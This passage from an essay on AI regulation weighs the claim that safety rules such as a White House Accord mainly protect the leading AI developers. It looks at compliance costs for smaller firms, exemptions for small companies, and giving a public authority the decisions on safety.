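Ferguson's suspicion rests on the broader claim that safety rules mainly protect the companies already in front. AI Central makes this argument about the White House Accord. The accord calls for measures that the six signatories already take, and it states that these "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress codified them, the signatories would comply from the first day, while smaller competitors would have to build everything from scratch. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere,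 objected to Amodei's proposal for a similar reason, writing that a small group of companies should not set the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". He evidently does not object to safety commitments in general, since Cohere signed the Paris Call.

This concern has some merit. A $5 million annual audit would take about a hundredth of a percent of revenue from a developer that earns $40 billion, but 10 percent from one that earns $50 million. However, the accord requires so little that a law copying it would be fairly cheap for everyone, and a stricter law would also restrain the signatories more. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that fears about entrenched companies deserve serious consideration but do not justify having no rules, especially when developers themselves warn of extraordinary consequences.

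Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small companies, as Illinois does with its audit requirement, or by paying for the tests when a small developer's model may be dangerous. The claim is strongest when the signatories themselves decide who is safe enough to buy chips or use a model. A public authority should make those decisions instead, and apply the same test to developers that signed and those that did not.
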